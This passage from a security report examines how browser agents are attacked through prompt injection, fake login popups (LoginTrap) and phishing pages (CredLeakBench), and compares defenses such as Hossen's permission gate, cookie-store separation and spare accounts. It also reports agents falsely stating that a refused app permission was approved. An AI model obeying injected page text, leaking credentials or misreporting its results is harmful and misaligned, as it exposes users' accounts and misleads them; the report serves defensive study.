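2. The service receives this list without going through the agent.
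3. When the agent tries to approve an app or register a webhook, the service compares the request with the list.
4. If the request isn't on the list, the service rejects it and shows the agent an error page.

Injected text can't change the list, because the software creates the list before the agent opens any page. This is close to Hardy's preferred fix for the confused deputy problem, which was to tie each permission to a specific request.

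With the gate in place, the agents still followed the note in all 70 attack runs, and the service rejected every request. Some agents retried after an error, which brought the total to 103 attempts. In another 73 runs, the user had asked for the access by name, and the service allowed it every time.

A result of zero successful attacks was almost guaranteed, because the list was empty in every attack run and the agent had no other way to get the access. A better test of the comparison used a task that named one account and a page that requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, and the gate stopped it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch itself and didn't try to approve the request in any of its eight runs.

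#### Limits of the gate

The gate depends on a correct list of the access named in the user's request. Hossen's software recognized only the two kinds of authorized request used in the experiments, and treated everything else as naming no access. Users phrase their requests in many ways, and misreading one could block access the user wanted or allow access they didn't.

Some requests also leave out details the gate requires. If a user asks the agent to finish the setup in a guide, the gate rejects the webhook address whether it comes from a legitimate guide or an attacker. The user would have to repeat the request with the address included.

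The test version also didn't check whether an app asked for more permissions than the task needed. A user might name an app that needs to read a calendar, but the app could also ask for permission to send email. Hossen acknowledges that a real system would have to list the permissions as well as the app and account.

Services would also have to recognize when an agent is acting for the user and receive the list through a channel that web pages can't alter. A company that runs agents on its own software could arrange this fairly easily. Google, Microsoft and many smaller services would have to support it for an agent that works across the web. A check in the agent's browser could cover webhooks, because the outgoing request contains the address. A check on app permissions needs the service's own record of what the app is requesting.

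An agent can't reach the approval button on an app's consent page unless the browser is signed in, so the gate on that button matters most after the user has signed in. ChatGPT's cloud browser stays signed in after a task, so weeks later an injection in an unrelated hotel review could lead the agent to a consent page for the attacker's app.

### A login presented as a prerequisite

An attacker who wants a password doesn't need the user to be signed in anywhere. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack in which a web page tells the agent it has to log in to continue. The login button leads to a fake page that sends whatever the agent enters to the attacker.

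The researchers copied 80 real web pages, including travel, shopping and entertainment pages, and added a popup to each. The popup had a login button and a close button, so the agent could continue without logging in. A language model, GPT-4o, wrote a message to suit each page without information about what the user would ask for. GPT-4o then predicted whether an agent would click the login button, once with and once without a reminder to avoid suspicious instructions, and revised any message that was predicted to fail. The fake login page had a description that matched the original website.

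The researchers gave agents running on GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information on the page. On average, the agents clicked the login button in 93 percent of runs and entered the user's sensitive information in 86 percent. When the researchers tried up to nine times on each page, the attack worked at least once on every page against every model.

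Attacks on GPT-4o in three different agent programs succeeded 68 to 89 percent of the time, with an average of 79 percent. In some of the failed attacks, the agent hadn't recognized the trap. It clicked the login button but then left the form incomplete or stopped early. An agent that is better at finishing tasks could therefore be easier to exploit, unless it also gets better at recognizing fake logins.

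Each run started in a fresh browser, but this gave little protection because the agents didn't need cookies or saved passwords. The background to each task included made-up sensitive information, and the agents copied it into the form. A browser without the user's logins is just as vulnerable if the user has put a password or other private details in the conversation.

This setup probably made the attack easier. An agent that receives personal details with its task may reasonably treat them as information to enter in forms. Most people looking for a restaurant wouldn't give the agent a password, so it would have none to reveal. Guo and colleagues report that warnings in the agent's instructions and supervision of its actions reduced the leaks but didn't eliminate them.

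### Recognizing a fake login page

More recent models also have trouble recognizing fake login pages. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) gave seven models made-up account details and had them use simulated websites for 15 fictional services. In the main test, the user gave the agent a link and asked it to sign in. Some links led to the genuine site and others to a phishing page, such as one with a misspelled address.

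The researchers also tried giving the agent a tool that compares a link with the service's official address. This table shows how often the agents leaked account details to phishing pages, and how often they failed to submit anything on genuine ones:

| Model | Leaks without the tool | Leaks with it | Genuine logins missed without the tool | Missed with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 12.5% | 25.5% | 4.2% |
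| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 12.5% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 14.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 20.3% | 14.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 62.5% | 5.2% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.5% | 39.1% | 3.1% | 4.7% |

For most of these models, the tool made the agent both safer and more useful, because the tool could also confirm that a genuine page was safe. Asking the agent to be careful interfered more with genuine logins. When the user told GPT-5-mini to check the site before logging in, leaks fell from 59.9 to 9.4 percent, but the agent failed to submit the form on 46.9 percent of genuine pages.

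Many of the remaining leaks involved pages at the correct address but without encryption, so someone intercepting the connection could read the password. These pages made up 12.5 percent of the phishing tests, exactly the leak rate of both Claude models with the tool, so they were probably the cases the tool missed. Intercepting the connection is easier on a shared Wi-Fi network than between a provider's cloud browser and a website.

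After entering a password on a phishing page, agents often went on to a second page that asked for identity or financial details, and filled that in too.

### Which defenses stop which attack

OpenAI's cloud browser has used three defenses at the login page. In July, the task stopped at that page. Since August, a separate model has checked for phishing before the user can sign in through a form that the browsing model can't see. The table compares how these defenses and Hossen's gate handle both kinds of attack. Its verdicts are inferred from how each defense works, not from tests on ChatGPT.

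| Defense | Fake login page | Genuine consent page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-in form outside the model's view | The agent has no password to give away, but the user might enter one | No protection if the account is already signed in |
| Phishing check | May catch it | Little protection, because the page is genuine |
| Task stops at every login | Protects the password, but perhaps not other details | Blocks the approval |
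| Hossen's gate | No protection | Blocks access that the task didn't name |

With the separate form, the attacker has to fool the user, because the agent doesn't have the password. OpenAI sends whatever the user enters straight to the page in the remote browser. If that page is fake, the attacker gets the password even though the model never sees it. The user can check the address first, but may be less suspicious of a request from ChatGPT than of one in an email.

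The form also protects only what the user types into it. If the user's date of birth is already in the conversation, the agent could enter it into a fake registration page itself. OpenAI tells users never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into the conversation. An attack like LoginTrap could collect much less from users who follow that advice.

The phishing check is therefore important, but outsiders can't easily judge its accuracy because OpenAI doesn't publish its error rates. The tool that Ahmed and colleagues tested had an advantage because it already had the official address of every service. OpenAI's check must handle small businesses and unfamiliar websites, where the right address may not be obvious. But it evaluates the reason for the request as well as the page, so it might detect that a hotel comparison shouldn't require an email login.

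The check is less useful against a malicious app on a consent page. If the user is already signed in, there is no sign-in request to check, and if not, the login page and the consent page that follows are both genuine. The user's best protection is the separate confirmation that ChatGPT is supposed to request before important actions. That would probably be enough in Hossen's test, where the user wanted only a summary, but it might not be in the SquareX attack, where the user wanted to share a document and might not read the list of permissions.

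Stopping at every login is the most reliable of OpenAI's three defenses. The agent can't approve an app, because it never gets past the login page, and the user never sees a password form. But the rule works only if the browser recognizes the page as a login. A fake page headed "Create your guest pass" could ask for a name, address and date of birth and look much like any other public form. A magic link that signs the agent in to the attacker's own account could also bypass the rule.

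#### The agent passes the request on

An agent that can't approve the access itself may ask the user to do it. Hossen also examined the agent's final answer in 53 of the runs in which the gate rejected an app permission. In 49 of them, the agent listed approving the request as a next step for the user. In two others, it reported that the access had been approved, although the service had refused it.

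An agent without logins could also read the note, follow the link and reach a login page. It might then send the user the link and say that the billing export is waiting for an approval. The user would probably open the link in their everyday browser, where they may already be signed in, and one click would give the attacker's app access to the account. Hossen didn't test this version, but the note would still be in the agent's context when it reached the login page.

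Hossen recommends showing users the service's decision directly and treating the agent's summary as if it contained text from the web page. For a browser without logins, ordinary software could report that the task stopped at a login and name the page that led to it. A user who had asked for a summary of a public page could then see that the login request came from that page.

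## Ego-Lite: agents inside the user's own accounts

Ego-Lite, a browser from Citro Labs, lets AI agents use the user's logins, which credential-free browsing withholds. The user and their agents work side by side in the same browser, so an agent that opens the user's webmail gets the inbox instead of a login page. Citro calls the agent's workspace "isolated", but the agent shares the user's logins and only its tabs are separate.

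### Why makers want the agent signed in

A fresh automated browser isn't signed in to anything, and websites often challenge it as a suspected bot. ColaOS's *ego lite*, a listing that repeats the product's pitch, contrasts Ego-Lite with automation tools that "struggle with login state". It lists dashboards, admin panels and social networks among the sites an agent can use, and a logged-out agent can do very little on these. The listing also reports that Ego-Lite finished four complex tasks up to 2.5 times as fast as Vercel's agent-browser. Four tasks is a small test, and the speed may come more from the software than from the logins.

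Google makes a similar case for programmers. Its Chrome DevTools for agents lets a coding agent inspect and control Chrome. In December 2025 Google added a way to connect the agent to the browser the programmer is already using, which many users had asked for, according to *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025). When a bug is behind a sign-in or appears only at the end of a long checkout, the programmer can hand over the page with the error already on screen instead of explaining how to reproduce it. Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* adds that asking an agent to sign in "often fails", and that many internal tools require a company-wide login or a private network.

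Manus started with a cloud browser, which it still considers ideal for most tasks. In November 2025 it released Browser Operator, an extension that works in the user's own Chrome or Edge. According to AlternativeTo's *Manus Browser Operator beta launches for local automation in Chrome and Edge* (2025), the extension gives the agent access to sites such as PitchBook and the Financial Times through the user's existing logins. Manus' *Cloud Browser* says the cloud browser's data center IP addresses can trigger CAPTCHAs and extra login checks, and recommends the user's own browser when this happens often.

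A local browser is also more private, because the cookies can stay on the user's computer. With the user's consent, Manus can save cookies from its cloud browser after a manual login and reuse them in later sessions. It encrypts them, but the user still has to trust another company to store them. Even with a local browser, the agent usually sends the content of the pages it reads to a language model on someone else's servers.

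### What a task space separates

Citro publishes instructions for agents that use Ego-Lite in a file called *ego-browser* (citrolabs). Each agent works in a "task space", which has its own tabs and "inherits the current user's login state by default". This is meant to keep the agent and the user out of each other's way, so that an agent can fill in a form while the user reads the news in another window.

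Separate tabs may not prevent every conflict. An agent testing a website might delete the site's cookies to see it as a new visitor would. If the user's windows share those cookies, the user would lose them too. That would be a nuisance, but the inherited logins are a more serious problem. In the resignation attack on Atlas, the agent needed only an open mailbox, and a task space with the user's logins would provide one.

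The risk is greater if the agent can read the session cookies themselves. If the agent uses a cookie without seeing it, an attacker who hijacks the agent can misuse the account only while the agent is running. If the agent can read the cookie, an injection can make it send the cookie to the attacker, who may then be able to use the account from another computer until the session ends. Ego-Lite gives agents direct access to Chrome's debugging protocol, which has commands for reading cookies that scripts on a web page can't see. Citro's instructions don't mention any limit on those commands. Even if Ego-Lite blocked them, the agent could still use the accounts.

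#### Rules the model has to follow

Ego-Lite has safeguards. The user and the agent cannot control a task space at the same time. The user can take over through the browser window, and the agent's next action then fails with an error message. Agents are also supposed to hand control to the user when a page needs a login, a CAPTCHA or a confirmation.

But some of these rules work only if the model obeys them. Citro Labs tells agents never to take control back without the user's approval, because the command for doing so "has no ownership check". It also tells them to get confirmation before claiming a task space that belongs to the user. An agent following an attacker's instructions might ignore both rules.

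A hijacked agent could also send data out in several ways. Its scripts run on the user's computer in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web page. They can contact a server without opening a page, and can upload a local file to a website if they have the file's path.

Citro also instructs agents to prefer Ego-Lite to any other web tool, even if the user only wants to open a web address. An agent comparing vacuum cleaners would therefore have access to the user's mailbox, even though it needs only public pages. The makers' case for using existing logins is strong for dashboards and admin panels, but doesn't apply here. The file's instructions for creating a task space don't include an option to leave out the logins.

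### Tabs, profiles and cookie stores

A cookie store is the collection of cookies a browser keeps. Tabs and windows in the same profile normally share one store, so opening another window doesn't sign anyone out.

A separate profile has its own cookies, saved passwords, history and extensions. A browser can also separate cookies without a new profile. A private window in Chrome starts with an empty, temporary cookie store, and Firefox's containers keep separate cookie stores within one profile but share its saved passwords.

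However, a separate store can still contain the user's logins. Agent-browser has a setting that copies one of the user's Chrome profiles to a temporary folder and starts a new browser from the copy. The agent can't damage the original cookies, but it is signed in to the same accounts, so a prompt injection can make it read the user's email just as easily as in Ego-Lite. The new browser also shares sessions on the websites' servers with the user's own browser, so if the agent clicks "Sign out" on a site, the user may be signed out as well.

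Other tools start with no saved logins and accumulate them gradually. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, has a built-in browser without the user's saved logins unless the user imports them. But it remembers any site the user signs in to there, and Anthropic advises users to be careful with sites that handle money or personal information.

| What is separate | Logins at the start of a task | Effect on the user if the agent deletes its cookies | Example |
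| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the tabs | All of the user's | Signed out | Ego-Lite, apparently |
| A cookie store copied from the user's profile | All of the user's when the tool made the copy | Stays signed in | agent-browser with an existing profile |
| A cookie store that starts empty and keeps logins | Those the user has added | Stays signed in | Claude Cowork's built-in browser |
| A new, empty cookie store each time | None | Stays signed in | Chrome DevTools for agents with a temporary profile |

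Some companies use "profile" to mean a set of logins that an agent can load. H Company, which makes browser agents, lets customers upload a profile of saved cookies and other session data so that the agent starts signed in. It contrasts this with a password vault, which supplies a login only when the agent reaches the login form. A vault is closer to least privilege, because a profile gives the agent access to every account in it before the agent has read its first page.

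#### A test for any product

Words such as "isolated", "separate" and "dedicated" don't reveal which of these arrangements a product uses. A user can find out in a few minutes with two websites where a mistake wouldn't matter:

1. Sign in to the first website in your own browser window. Then start the agent and open that site in the agent's window. If your account appears, the agent has your logins.
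2. Make sure you are signed out of the second website everywhere. Sign in to it in the agent's window, then open it in your own. If your account appears there too, both windows share a cookie store. If it doesn't, the stores are probably separate, and any account that appeared in step 1 came from a copy.
3. End the task, start an unrelated one and open the second website in the agent's new window. If you are still signed in, the product keeps logins between tasks.

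With credential-free browsing that deletes cookies after each task, all three checks end at a login page. Looking at the pages directly is better than asking the agent, which may misread them. The test doesn't cover saved passwords or show whether the agent can open files on the computer, but if the agent's browser offers to fill in the login form, it has saved passwords too.

manolito_nora, a user of Grok Bot, an agent product that works with the coding tool Cursor, ran into a similar check by accident. In *Grok Bot*, a post on Cursor's forum, the user reported that signing in to a site in one agent's browser left a second agent signed out. In Ego-Lite, every task space inherits the user's logins by default. Keeping the agents' logins separate limits the harm from an injection, because an attacker who takes over the second agent doesn't get the first agent's account. But the user reported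 the separation as a fault, because signing in twice was a nuisance and the user had understood from the product's announcement that all the agents would share one login.

### Permission for the whole browser

Before an agent can connect to a programmer's own Chrome, the programmer has to turn on remote debugging, which is off by default. Chrome then asks for permission each time the agent requests a connection, and displays a banner while the connection is active.

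These steps protect well against an unknown program trying to take control of the browser, but much less against prompt injection. Suppose a programmer allows a connection so that the agent can fix a chart on a company dashboard. Google warns that the agent then has access to "all data in your browser profile", including cookies and open tabs. If the dashboard displays a customer's comment containing an injection, the agent could obey it and open the programmer's email. Google advises programmers to connect only agents they trust, but a page can fool even a well-designed agent.

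According to Google's *Get started with Chrome DevTools for agents*, the tool defaults to the safer arrangement of starting a new Chrome instance with its own profile. The programmer can also choose a temporary profile. The programmer could sign in to the dashboard in a separate profile and leave personal accounts out of it. But if the dashboard uses a company-wide login, signing in may also open many of the employer's other tools.

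Manus also asks before it takes control. Its agent works in a dedicated group of tabs where the user can watch, take over or stop it. Manus says users can withdraw access at any time and that the agent doesn't need or see their passwords. As with OpenAI's sign-in form, hiding the password doesn't limit what the agent can do in an open session. The tab group makes the agent's work easier to follow, but Manus also says the agent "reaches what you can reach".

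It's less clear how long the permission lasts. Manus' *Browser Operator* describes a permission request when the user assigns a task that needs the web. Elsewhere, Manus writes that once authorized, the extension works in the local browser "on every task". If so, a user who turned it on for a PitchBook report would also expose their accounts during a restaurant search the next day, unless they turned it off first.

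The browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app doesn't use the user's Chrome profile. But when a site requires a login, ChatGPT may suggest switching to Chrome if OpenAI's extension can use a session already open there, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. This saves the user a login, but it moves the agent from a browser with a few accounts to one that may have dozens.

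### Spare accounts

An agent can also start signed in to accounts other than the user's main ones. Eigent, which makes a desktop agent, recommends test accounts or accounts created for automation. It also advises users not to import sessions with broad administrative access unless they need them, and to remove the cookies after temporary work.

Suppose the owner of a small business wants an agent to update a sales spreadsheet every week. The owner creates a second account with the document service, shares only that spreadsheet with it and signs the agent in to it. A hijacked agent could still leak the sales figures or fill the spreadsheet with nonsense, but it couldn't open the payroll. The document service enforces this limit regardless of what the injection makes the model do.

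This approach makes Ego-Lite much easier to defend. The owner could keep another browser for everyday work and sign in to Ego-Lite only with the spare account. Every task space would conveniently share that login, and the browser would hold little else to steal. An injection might still reach files on the computer, so a separate computer or a cloud browser would be safer.

The protection disappears if the owner also signs in to the main account in Ego-Lite. Many services let one browser stay signed in to two accounts at once, so an agent may need only a click to switch between them. The spare account therefore needs its own cookie store as well as its own password.

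Programmers can often use spare accounts without losing much, since test versions of websites usually have test users with invented data. They would need their own session mainly for bugs that don't appear in the test account. The research that Manus advertises could require a second subscription to an expensive database. Some social networks allow only one account per person, and a new account with a health insurer wouldn't contain the user's claims.

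Email falls in between. A spare mailbox can't answer messages sent to the main one, but the user could set up a rule that forwards only travel confirmations to it. An agent could then build an itinerary without seeing the rest of the user's mail. An attacker who took over the agent couldn't use that mailbox to reset the user's other passwords unless an account listed it as a recovery address. The attacker could still use the booking references in the confirmations to cancel the flights.
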